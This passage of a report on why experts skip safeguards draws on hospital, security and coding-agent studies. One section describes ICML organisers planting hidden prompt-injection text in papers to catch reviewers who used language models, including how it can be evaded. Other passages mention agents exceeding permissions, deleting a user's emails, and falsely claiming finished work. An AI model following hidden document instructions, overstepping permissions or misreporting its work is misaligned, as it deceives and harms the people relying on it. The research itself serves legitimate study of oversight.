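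The study recorded whether colleagues were present but not whether those colleagues cleaned their own hands, so it is better evidence that people behave well when someone might see them than that they copy each other. This may also explain why having others present helped in Iowa but not in Chicago. In the Chicago study, an observer followed people into the room, so they were never alone even without colleagues there.

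Experienced people still seem to care what colleagues think. In *Infection prevention knowledge and perceptions*, a survey of about 800 intensive care staff in Finland, those who had worked longer tended to give more weight to others' opinions of their hand-cleaning. Nurses gave these opinions more weight than doctors did.

Colleagues can also push people towards a safeguard. *Which boosts hand hygiene long term*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a California hospital that offered every employee $1,200 if the whole hospital met a hand-cleaning target. Doctors weren't employees, so they couldn't earn the bonus, but their lapses counted against everyone else. The article suggests that peer pressure may work better than money, but the bonus gave employees a reason to apply that pressure, so the two effects are hard to separate.

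### Friends' security settings on Facebook

The main experiment on social proof in computer security tested the general public. In *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof* (2014), Das, Kramer and colleagues showed each of 50,000 Facebook users one of eight announcements about optional security features, including a form of two-factor login. Seven used social proof, and the eighth didn't mention friends.

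The most effective announcement simply gave the number of the user's friends who used security features. It led 37 per cent more viewers to explore the features than an announcement that didn't mention friends. This increase is relative, so if 10 in 100 viewers explored the features after the announcement that didn't mention friends, about 14 in 100 would after the one that did. More people adopted the features as a result, but among those who explored them, people who had seen an announcement mentioning friends were no more likely to adopt them than people who hadn't.

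Social proof therefore seems to have worked by drawing people's attention to the features rather than by convincing them that the features were worth using. Experts usually know about the safeguards they skip, so a message like this may have less effect on them. But a security engineer may trust other engineers' judgement more than a Facebook user trusts friends' judgement about passwords. We can't determine from the experiment which matters more, and applying it to experts is an inference.

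Other people's behaviour can also put someone off a safeguard. In *Social Cybersecurity*, Das reports that social influence helps security features that people can see others using, and often hurts less visible ones. According to a Futurum Careers article about the work of two of Das's co-authors, people who take extra precautions may also look paranoid. In *The paranoia-disaffiliation hypothesis*, Das thinks the image of security enthusiasts as "shady geeks" may discourage everyone else, but invites other researchers to test the idea formally.

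If visibility matters as much for coding agents, it probably encourages people to use bypass mode. Everyone on a team can see that a colleague's agent finished a job overnight, but few will notice whether it ran in a sandbox.

### What agent users copy from each other

There seems to be no comparable experiment on people who use coding agents. Willison's audience cheered when he told them to always use bypass mode, but not when he told them never to use it. Their reaction illustrates what an enthusiast might learn from other enthusiasts, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their settings.

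Wu and colleagues' survey comes closest to measuring social pressure. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also felt more pressure to keep up with others, but the correlation was only 0.21 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.35). The question was also about finished code rather than commands. One respondent said an agent was creating more work than it saved, but "we are very pressured to use it."

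Developers copy each other's agent configuration files, which tell an agent how to behave in a project. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 of these files from public projects and found that 10.1 per cent were exact duplicates of files in independent projects. In 75.5 per cent of the pairs of identical files, the two files came from different organisations. A few popular files could account for much of the second figure, because 100 copies of one file make 4,950 pairs. Madatha works for an IT company and proposes a system for managing such files, but the duplicates are easy to verify.

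Copying a project's permissions is riskier than copying a file that describes its coding style, which is harmless. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public agent setups and found that 165 of them (6.2 per cent) approved broad types of command in advance, such as running any Python program. The researchers looked mainly for projects that advertise or distribute agent tools, so the share may be different elsewhere. They also didn't measure how many people had adopted these setups or whether the agents ran in sandboxes.

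Public instructions that recommend bypass mode, including advice from Anthropic's engineers, often say to use it in a container. But a developer can easily copy a one-line setting without the container its author used.

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, spread quickly despite published warnings. It came out in November 2025 and had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub by August 2026, according to *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which also cites an analysis of 470 security advisories about it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker take control of a user's OpenClaw and run programs on the user's computer if the user clicked a malicious link. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) found that 35.3 per cent of the weaknesses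 in users' security reports concerned access, such as weak logins or agents exceeding their permissions.

GitHub shows a project's star count to every visitor, much as the Facebook announcement showed how many friends used a feature. But a star is only a bookmark, and people may have adopted OpenClaw because it was useful rather than because it was popular. A growing number of its users also lack technical skills. OpenClaw's rise therefore illustrates how social proof might work among experts but doesn't measure its effect.

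### Confidence in one's own skill

Experts can also skip a safeguard because they trust themselves to manage without it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 115 practitioners, 73 per cent said they fully understood how their agents behaved. But 63 per cent had doubts about what agents claimed to be doing, so at least 41 people gave both answers. These answers are compatible, since someone can understand how an agent works and still distrust its reports. In the researchers' interviews with 18 practitioners, though, almost half described only a partial understanding or none, perhaps because gaps in understanding are easier to notice in conversation than in a tick-box survey.

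Wu and colleagues cite two studies in which people misjudged their own work with AI. In one, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. In the other, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may have disappeared, but that doesn't mean people have become better at judging their own performance. Neither study tested whether people overestimate their ability to catch a dangerous command.

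There is less evidence on whether professionals think they are safer than their peers. Neither survey of agent users reports how developers rated their own risk compared with their colleagues'. Even if most developers thought they were safer than average, they could be right. If 5 developers in 100 cause nearly all the accidents, the other 95 are safer than average.

People can also be overconfident in a tool rather than in themselves, as Yue was after her agent succeeded with the trial inbox. Windows Central reported that she noticed the deletions quickly but couldn't stop the agent from her phone. Someone who relies on noticing trouble in time also needs a way to stop it.

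### When skill can replace a safeguard

Experts are often right to trust their skill, as they are with many of the alarms and drug alerts they ignore. The cost formula can show how good an expert has to be. If someone who skips a check would still prevent a share k of the harm by noticing trouble in time, the check pays its user only when

c < (1 − k) × p × e × s × L

The ten-second check in the earlier example saved about 13 seconds on average for a user who bore the whole loss. An expert who would prevent more than about 23 per cent of the harm unaided can therefore save time by skipping it. If the mishap wasted 4,000 hours instead of 40, the expert would have to prevent more than 99 per cent of the harm for skipping to save time. This assumes the check works equally well on the problems the expert would miss.

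Few people know how good they are at catching an agent's mistakes, and they can learn this only if they soon find out when they were wrong. A programmer who misjudges a change may see a test fail within minutes, but one who approves a command that leaks a password may never find out. Better agents can make this learning harder. Wu and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures.

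Skill also helps more when faults are easy to see. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51 per cent of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41 per cent often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. The effects of a command can be even harder to see than faults in code.

When harm is reversible, an expert can notice it late and still undo it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues relied on backups and Git, which stores earlier versions of files, to recover from an agent's mistakes. When a deletion was justified, the same person preferred to do it themselves.

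When an agent rewrites a function, a developer with good tests and a saved earlier version can quickly see mistakes and undo them. If the same agent has access to customer records and an open network connection, the developer may not be able to do either. Success at the first task is little evidence of skill at the second, though it may make the developer equally confident about both.

### Telling these causes apart

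Colleagues can behave alike without influencing each other. In Lankford and colleagues' study, hand-washing fell from 53 per cent in the old building to 23 per cent in the new one, although every patient's room there had a sink for staff. The hospital had become busier, its layout was unfamiliar, and the hallway sinks were gone.

Suppose half of the observations came from each building and colleagues had no influence on each other. In the combined data, junior staff would still wash 44 per cent of the time when a senior colleague washed and 34 per cent when the senior colleague didn't, entirely because of the difference between the buildings. Tiredness at the end of a shift could produce a similar pattern, since Dai and colleagues found that hand-cleaning falls as the hours pass.

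Shared tools cause a similar problem. Two developers on a team may both use auto mode because Anthropic made it the default, not because either copied the other. Researchers could follow developers who change teams but keep the same tool and type of work. They could also study public project records. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using agents' configuration files to compare projects that give agents more or less autonomy. The dates of changes to these files might show whether developers loosen permissions soon after a respected colleague does, although the files don't record every setting.

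*Intervening with healthcare workers' hand hygiene compliance, knowledge, and perception* reports a randomised trial in an Indonesian hospital that included training for role models. Hand-cleaning improved in both departments that received this training, but only one did significantly better than the control group. The trial compared just four departments, so local differences could explain the result.

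A company could tell a random half of its developers how many colleagues run their coding agents in a sandbox, much as researchers have sent doctors letters comparing them with their peers. Workload and tools would be similar in both halves, so a large difference in sandbox use would probably come from the message. The company could also tell some developers that colleagues could see their settings. If the message worked only for them, they would probably be trying to avoid their colleagues' disapproval rather than learning what is safe.

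Testing confidence requires a different experiment, such as asking developers to predict what percentage of planted dangerous commands they would refuse, then measuring the percentage they do refuse. Anthropic's testers refused about 14 per cent. If developers predicted 80 per cent and refused no more than those testers did, they would be badly overconfident.

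## Training, feedback and monitoring

Employers can try to get experts to use a safeguard while leaving them able to skip it. They can teach experts about the danger, give them a checklist, tell them how they compare with colleagues, or record what they do. In the largest trials, teaching alone changed very little. Feedback and monitoring did more, but some or all of the improvement usually disappeared once the feedback or monitoring ended.

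### Phishing training

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. They included doctors, nurses and office staff as well as IT workers, so most weren't experts on computer security. All of them had to take a yearly security course that covers phishing.

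Between January and October 2023, the security team sent every employee a fake phishing email in each of eight months. Anyone who clicked the link failed the test. In four of the five groups, people who failed then saw a training page. Some pages gave advice to read and others asked questions, and each kind came in a general version and a version about the email the person had fallen for. In the fifth group, the control, people who failed saw only an error message.

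The groups assigned to training failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, whose average failure rate across the ten emails was about 14 per cent. After adjustment for other factors, their odds of failing were 9.5 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.905, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31 per cent clicked on one about vacation policy.

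Few staff got much training. Only those who clicked saw the page, typically about a tenth of staff in any month. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and users completed 24 per cent of them. The 1.7 points are therefore a fair measure of what the programme achieved, but weak evidence of how the lessons would affect someone who read them.

People who completed an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of failing later than people who were offered one and didn't complete it. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because completing a page of written advice brought no such benefit. Each additional written lesson a person completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of failing, even after adjustment for earlier failures. But people had to answer every question to finish the interactive lesson,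 while they only had to click a button under the text to finish the written one, so completing the interactive lesson may have selected for more conscientious people.

The yearly course made no detectable difference. People who had taken it in the past month failed about as often as those whose training was more than a year out of date. Nobody had randomised when employees took the course, but a large benefit that faded over the year should still have shown up.

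Earlier trials were no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and found that those trained after clicking did worse than those who received no training. The same group's *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for failing again, so most of the benefit may come from being reminded of phishing. The 2024 study also found that training could leave employees overconfident.

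*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result, a 52 per cent fall in susceptibility within six to eight months of simulated emails and immediate feedback. A fall over time is hard to interpret without an untrained comparison group, because the later emails may have been less tempting. Holidays can also reduce clicking, and about a quarter of employees in that study were on leave in any given week of the summer.

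Applying any of this to security engineers is an inference. They might pay more attention to the lessons, but they also have less to learn. The protocol for a trial on antibiotics, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, likewise notes that teaching doctors guidelines they already know may not change what they prescribe. Users of coding agents don't seem to lack knowledge either, since developers who had heard of incidents were no more careful in approving actions.

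Education can still be useful when combined with other measures. A trial in 25 rural Chinese clinics, described in *Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing*, combined guidelines and communication training for doctors with leaflets for parents and a monthly meeting to review prescriptions. After six months, the combined measures had cut antibiotic prescribing for children's colds and similar infections by 29 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 42). Because the trial tested the measures together, it can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of doctors knowing that colleagues would review their prescriptions every month.

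### The Michigan checklist

A checklist gives people information when they need it rather than months earlier. In the most famous example, staff in Michigan intensive care units adopted five steps to prevent infections from catheters placed in large veins. They were to wash their hands, cover the patient and themselves with sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters the patient no longer needed.

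Pronovost and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, analysed 103 intensive care units. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months of the intervention. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Infection rates don't directly show how often staff skipped the preventive steps before or after the intervention.

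Besides using the checklist, each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, kept the necessary supplies together on a cart, and received regular reports of its own infection rate. Nurses could also stop a doctor who missed a step, except in an emergency. This may have mattered a great deal, because junior staff in the Chicago study of hand-washing rarely washed when a senior colleague didn't. A rule like Michigan's gives a nurse permission to object instead of going along.

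The project had no control group, so its results don't show whether the checklist, the nurses' new authority or the reports contributed most to the improvement. Pronovost himself later joined the sociologist Charles Bosk and others in criticising the popular story that a simple checklist was responsible for all of it.

Infections may also have been falling anyway. During an English programme modelled on Michigan's, the rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 catheter-days. But in their evaluation, *'Matching Michigan'*, Bion and colleagues (2013) found that the decline didn't speed up after units were trained, and thought much of it was part of a wider trend. English hospitals were already under heavy pressure to reduce infections, so the programme had less room to make a difference than Michigan's.

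### Comparing doctors with their peers

Meeker and colleagues tested three ways of discouraging antibiotics for infections that antibiotics don't help, such as acute bronchitis. The trial, published in 2016, covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and lasted 18 months. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes the interventions:

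- **Suggested alternatives:** the records software proposed treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Accountable justification:** the software asked clinicians to write down why they were prescribing an antibiotic, and the explanation went into the patient's record.
- **Peer comparison:** clinicians got a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the colleagues who had the lowest rates.

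Every clinician, including those in the control group, also received education about the guidelines. Inappropriate prescribing fell in all the groups. It fell significantly further with justification and peer comparison than in the control group, but not with suggested alternatives.

Linder and colleagues then followed the practices for a year after the interventions ended. The table shows the share of visits at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately.

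| Group | When the interventions ended | A year later | Gap with control, at the end | Gap with control, a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | – | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

After a year, only the peer comparison group still differed significantly from the control group. It had kept more than half of its advantage, while the justification group had lost most of its own. The researchers suggest that clinicians noticed at once when the software stopped asking for reasons, whereas the monthly emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. Debra Goff, a pharmacist who wasn't involved in the trial, told CIDRAP that doctors are competitive and nobody wants to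 be a "low performer". The result fits both explanations, and the trial doesn't show which is right.

Suggested alternatives had no detectable effect, but their row in the table looks better than that because many of the clinicians in it were also getting peer comparison or writing justifications. Practices could receive any combination of the three interventions. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports that the two effective interventions prevented one unnecessary prescription for every eight patients. That effect is larger than either gap in the table, so the figure may describe the two interventions combined.

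The volunteers in this trial may have been unusually willing to change. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot of the same three interventions, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent in a year, but none of the interventions had a significant effect on it. The improvement seems to have been associated with something the participants had in common, perhaps the educational module or just being in a study. Without the comparison between groups, each intervention would have looked very effective. A clinician can also improve the measured rate without changing treatment, by recording a diagnosis for which antibiotics are acceptable.

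*Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* found a similar partial relapse in 29 primary care practices. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 35.2 per cent of visits for respiratory illness before they received education and peer-comparison feedback, 23.0 per cent during the programme, and 28.9 per cent in the 14 months after the feedback stopped. The later rise reversed about half of the improvement. The study compared time periods rather than randomised groups, so other changes over those years could have affected the figures.

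Linder thought it might make sense for clinics to keep such interventions permanently, given how little they cost.

### A letter from the Chief Medical Officer

In the largest trial of feedback, *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016) identified 1,581 English general practices whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top fifth for their area. England's Chief Medical Officer sent a single letter to every doctor in a randomly chosen half of these practices. The letter said that the practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80 per cent of its neighbours and suggested three ways to prescribe less, such as giving patients a prescription to use only if they didn't get better.

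Over the next six months, pharmacies dispensed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients for practices that got the letter and 131.3 for those that didn't. This 3.3 per cent difference amounts to an estimated 73,406 fewer items. Printing and postage cost about 6 pence per item avoided.

The 3.3 per cent fall in the English trial can't be compared directly with the larger American reductions, because the American figures cover only visits at which antibiotics were inappropriate, while the English ones cover all antibiotics, including those that patients needed. If a third of the English prescriptions were unnecessary and the whole reduction came out of that third, the letter prevented about 10 per cent of unnecessary prescriptions. Encouragingly, the drugs that declined were mainly those that doctors use for coughs and sore throats. But Hallsworth and colleagues had no data on patients' health,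 so they couldn't rule out that some people went without an antibiotic they needed.

The effect showed no sign of fading over the six months. The researchers then sent the letter to the control practices too, so it is unknown how long the effect would have lasted. In the following month, the difference between the groups was no longer significant, as expected if the letter also worked on the control practices.

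The trial can't separate the effect of the comparison with other practices from the effects of the sender's prestige and the practical advice. Posters and leaflets for waiting rooms, tested in the same practices, made no significant difference to prescribing over the next four months, which suggests that information aimed at patients is a poor substitute. Gold, Ratajczak and colleagues (2021) report in *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices* that the Chief Medical Officer now writes to the highest prescribers every year.

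Feedback of this kind needs a sensible measure of good conduct. Approval rates would be a bad measure for users of coding agents, since most commands are harmless. A company could instead plant safe imitations of dangerous commands among the real permission prompts, then tell each developer every month what share they caught and how the best of their colleagues did. This would resemble simulated phishing, except that developers wouldn't need to read a lesson to benefit.

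### Cameras and badges

When the employer gives feedback on prescribing, it uses records that doctors create anyway. Hand-cleaning leaves no such record, so hospitals that want to give feedback on it have to watch staff.

In *Using high-technology to enforce low-technology safety measures* (2012), Armellino, Hussain and colleagues put cameras over every sink and sanitiser dispenser in a 17-bed intensive care unit near New York. Sensors in the doorways recorded when people went in or out, and auditors watching the video judged whether they had cleaned their hands. For 16 weeks, the auditors kept their results from the staff, and the hand-cleaning rate was 6.5 per cent. The hospital then displayed the results continuously on boards in the hallways and emailed summaries to supervisors. The rate was 81.6 per cent over the next 16 weeks and 87.9 per cent over the following 75 weeks.

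This is by far the largest change in any of these studies, but the 6.5 per cent reflects a strict measure of compliance. Becker's ASC's *Remote Video Auditing, Real-Time Feedback Increases Hand Hygiene Compliance* reports that staff passed only if they cleaned their hands within ten seconds of entering or leaving the room, whether or not they wore gloves. A nurse who walked to the bedside, put down a tray and then used sanitiser could have failed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from staff learning to clean their hands in time to be counted. This is unlikely to explain the whole 75-point rise, but the true improvement was probably smaller.

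The cameras were already running in the first 16 weeks, so filming alone can't have produced the change. Some part of the feedback did, whether the running score in the hallway, the emails to supervisors or a new sense that the hospital cared. The study had only one unit and no control group. *Candid camera boosts HCW hand hygiene rates* reports that hand-cleaning also improved in adjacent units. The habit may have spread from the monitored unit, or the whole hospital may have been improving for some other reason.

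Donna Armellino, who led the surveillance programme, told Relias Media in *Cameras + feedback = 88% HH compliance* that the hospital had expected staff to worry about being constantly watched, but that these concerns "disappeared very quickly." Her role makes her a less than ideal source on how staff felt. Cost was the more obvious drawback, and it kept the hospital from extending the system beyond intensive care.

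Badges allow monitoring on a much larger scale. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied 71 units in 42 hospitals where caregivers wore badges that recorded each time they used a dispenser. The units started at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate the effect of monitoring from any general trend. Caregivers without badges showed no change when monitoring began, which also suggests that the badges caused the change among those who wore them.

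Hand-cleaning rose sharply when monitoring began and kept improving for 20 months. It then declined, and after three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, which was still well above the level before monitoring, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The researchers calculated that at this rate of decline the benefit would take ten years to disappear, though projecting that far ahead from three years of data is little more than a guess. Units that started with better hand-cleaning gained more from the badges.

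Later, nine units stopped monitoring individuals but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. Use fell below its level from before the badges arrived. Staats and colleagues suggest that monitoring had crowded out the caregivers' own motivation, so that people who once cleaned their hands because they thought they should came to do it because they were being monitored, and lost that reason when individual monitoring ended.

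That would be an important side effect, but nine units are weak evidence for it. The hospitals chose which units would stop monitoring, and they may have picked those where managers had already lost interest in hand hygiene. Hand hygiene in those units might have declined even with the badges. A company that randomly chose where to withdraw monitoring could settle the question.

A smaller study had a similar result. Lacey, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of automatic video auditing with real-time feedback*, used software to judge how well hospital staff washed their hands and to tell them immediately. Staff at first washed more often and more thoroughly, but both measures had returned to their starting levels by the end of the study. The researchers think staff may have relied on the technology to keep track and stopped doing so themselves.

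Research on hand hygiene rarely shows which part of a system is effective. In a review of electronic systems, *Effects of the Implementation of Intelligent Technology for Hand Hygiene in Hospitals*, only four studies tested a single component, such as reminders or feedback, and most combined more than three. *Comparison of two electronic hand hygiene systems using real-time feedback* is one of the few direct comparisons. Staff of a four-bed unit cleaned their hands 69.5 per cent of the time with alerts tied to a patient's catheters and other devices, and 59.1 per cent with a basic badge system. For feedback to work, staff also have to believe the results. *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs* studied hospitals that relied on human observers, and even the auditors doubted the results, partly because they suspected that people behaved better when they noticed an auditor.

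### Hidden phrases at a machine learning conference

The clearest case of monitoring among AI experts comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, where AI researchers broke a rule they had recently promised to follow. The rule protects the integrity of peer review and does not concern dangerous AI.

ICML had two policies on the use of language models in reviewing for its 2026 conference. Policy A banned them, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that everyone assigned to Policy A had chosen it or said they were happy with either policy. ICML's *LLM Policy* warned that reviewers who broke their assigned policy could have their own papers rejected.

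The organisers caught violators with a form of prompt injection. To the PDF of every submitted paper, they added an instruction that human readers couldn't see, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a Policy A review, a person checked that the reviewer wasn't commenting on the hidden text. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

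They found 795 offending reviews, about 1 per cent of all reviews, by 506 people. Fifty-one of them had used a language model for more than half of their reviews. The conference deleted the offending reviews and rejected 497 papers, which belonged to 398 of the reviewers. The other 108 had no active submission of the relevant kind.

The 1 per cent figure understates how often people broke the rule. It includes Policy B reviews in the total, though only Policy A reviewers could break the ban. If half of all reviews fell under Policy A, the detected rate among them was about 2 per cent. The trick also failed when a model did not follow the hidden instruction, which happened up to a fifth of the time in most of the organisers' tests. And it only caught reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in the output. Someone who rewrote the output, or asked a model about a few paragraphs copied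 from the paper, would probably have gone undetected.

The method was also publicly known for almost the entire review period, and Agarwal and colleagues say it isn't difficult to get around. The reviewers they caught had therefore missed or ignored the news, then submitted text without noticing that it contained two odd phrases.

Suppose that breaking the rule and using a language model saved a reviewer 5 hours, and that having a paper rejected as a penalty meant 100 hours of extra work and delay. The shortcut would save time on average only if the chance of getting caught was below 5 per cent. For someone who pasted in a model's answer, the chance was probably about 80 per cent. Reviewers who did this with a paper at stake must have thought detection very unlikely, if they thought about it at all. So the severe penalty did little to deter reviewers who didn't expect to be caught.

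The affair doesn't show how many reviewers the penalty deterred, because no comparison group faced the same ban without the penalty. It also doesn't show how the 497 rejections affected reviewers' later behavior. Reviewers at a later conference may take the ban more seriously, or they may just strip the hidden text out of the PDF first.

The penalty also affected people who had done nothing wrong. A machine learning paper usually has several authors, and all of them lost their submission because of how one had reviewed someone else's work. Other authors lost reviews of their own papers, and the organisers had to look for replacement reviewers mid-process. The organisers also expected some people whose papers they had rejected to stop responding, but a few wrote in to admit the violation and accept the result.

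## Defaults, requirements and fewer interruptions

Employers and software companies can also change the system so that a safeguard takes less effort or the work can't go ahead without it. Such changes have often changed behaviour much more than training has, although few of the projects that tested them had a control group. They can also stop necessary work. One trial of a drug alert that doctors couldn't simply dismiss ended early because the alert delayed patients' treatment.

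### Compulsory two-factor login

In May 2022, when two-factor login was still optional for most programmers on GitHub, only about 16.5 per cent of active users had turned it on, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*. The figure for npm, a library of JavaScript packages that GitHub runs, was 6.44 per cent. Many of these people write software that other companies depend on, so an attacker who takes over one account can put malicious code into thousands of products.

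GitHub began requiring two-factor login in March 2023, starting with the contributors whose accounts could do the most damage. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95 per cent of those who received the requirement that year enrolled. Adoption among all active contributors, including many who hadn't yet received the requirement, rose by 54 per cent in relative terms. From a starting share of 16.5 per cent, that would bring adoption to only about 25 per cent, though the 54 and 16.5 per cent figures cover slightly different groups.

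The requirement must have caused most of the increase in two-factor login. There was no control group, and two-factor login was becoming more common everywhere, but that general trend would hardly have led 95 per cent of one group to adopt it within about a year. It is less clear whether the requirement prevented many break-ins, because GitHub published no count of hijacked accounts before and after.

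GitHub also worked hard to make the requirement easy to meet. Support requests about two-factor login fell by a third even as more people used it. Twenty-eight days after setup, GitHub asked users to check that their second factor still worked. The company says this helped 25 per cent of them repair a faulty setup before it locked them out.

Google went further with its own staff and in early 2017 began requiring every employee to log in with a security key, a small USB device that then cost about $20. The key works only on the genuine website, so attackers can't log in as an employee who falls for a fake login page. Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that, as of July 2018, nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on a work account since the change.

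Google didn't say how many employees had lost accounts to phishing before, and it could count only the takeovers it knew about. Still, zero is striking for a company that size. The phishing training at UC San Diego Health tried to stop people clicking and achieved little, whereas Google's employees may have clicked as often as before without losing their accounts.

The keys were also more convenient than what they replaced. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, analysed a two-year deployment that began inside Google. CyberScoop reports that people spent nearly two-thirds less time logging in with keys than with codes sent by text message. Three per cent of logins with codes failed even when the user did everything right, and none did with keys. In the cost formula, the key raised e, the share of harm prevented, and lowered c, the effort of each use. Few of the safeguards that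 experts skip offer both benefits.

### Deadlines for patches

In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which required federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw on a public list of those that attackers had already exploited. The standard deadline was two weeks for newer flaws and six months for those with identifiers from before 2021.

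The list saves administrators some of the sorting they complained about to Li and colleagues, because it identifies the few urgent flaws. A deadline may also change who gets the blame, since an administrator whose patch crashes a live service can point to a government order. That should make waiting less attractive. In the earlier patching example, waiting was a bad choice for the organisation once attackers were using the flaw, so the directive requires what the agency should have wanted anyway.

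CISA said in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days sooner than other flaws, and 36 days sooner on machines exposed to the internet. Neither figure isolates the effect of the directive, since administrators also have reason to hurry when attackers are already using a flaw. The security-ratings company Bitsight also found in 2024 that organisations of all kinds, most of them not bound by the directive, took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others.

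Bitsight's comparison is a better guide. It found that federal agencies were 56 per cent more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. The agencies may have bigger security teams and closer supervision, so the order may not be the only cause of the difference. Bitsight sells its measurements, but it had no obvious reason to favour the government in this case.

A patching deadline is a much weaker requirement than GitHub's two-factor login rule, which takes a few minutes to meet and rarely breaks anything. An administrator facing a two-week deadline still has to test the patch, schedule a restart and fix whatever goes wrong.

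### A drug alert that doctors couldn't dismiss

A hard stop blocks an action until a condition is met, instead of only warning about it. Since doctors override most drug alerts, a hospital might reasonably want to remove the override button for the most dangerous drug combinations.

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested this with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial covered one drug interaction, in which the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen the effect of the anti-clotting drug warfarin enough to cause serious bleeding. When a clinician in the intervention group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, the software blocked the order. The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because there were some ways around it.

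A response counted as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded successfully to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent) in the intervention group, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) in the control group. Few of the medical or security interventions described so far changed experts' behaviour as much in a randomised trial.

The researchers nevertheless ended the trial early because four patients in the intervention group had their treatment delayed, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Either drug can be urgent, and for some patients the combination is the best choice if somebody monitors their blood.

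It is hard to say whether the alert did more good than harm. If the intervention group had responded at the control group's rate, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have succeeded instead of 111, so the block seems to have prevented roughly 85 risky orders. If 1 in 50 of those orders would have led to a serious bleed, the alert prevented one or two bleeds. It also caused four delays, so whether it did more good than harm depends on how dangerous those delays were. The trial measured orders, so we can't tell from it how many bleeds there would have been.

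A mistake in the rule behind an ordinary alert wastes a few seconds of the doctor's time, but the same mistake in a hard stop can make the patient miss a day of treatment. A hard stop therefore has to be right much more often than an alert, or its designer has to provide a quick way to get an exception. If that way is very quick, the old problem returns, because busy doctors will learn to use it every time.

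Hard stops work best when the person can satisfy the condition and carry on. GitHub's requirement works this way, as does a machine that won't start until its guard is closed. The Philadelphia alert was different because some doctors needed what it blocked. Reason's necessary violations arise from the same kind of conflict, but these doctors couldn't easily get around the block.

### Fewer hospital alarms

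Hospitals have had more success by removing alarms than by demanding that nurses answer them all. In 2014, Whalen and colleagues described the best-known project, on a heart unit at Boston Medical Center. The unit's monitors had a mid-level alarm, called a warning, that sounded when a patient's heart rate strayed slightly from normal and stopped by itself when the rate recovered. Nurses didn't need to act on most of these warnings.

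The team widened the default heart-rate limits and removed most of the warnings. It raised the important ones to the highest alarm level, which keeps sounding until a nurse responds. Nurses could also adjust the limits for a patient whose normal rate was unusual. The San Francisco patient whose heart rate stayed just above the alarm limit would have benefited from any of these changes.

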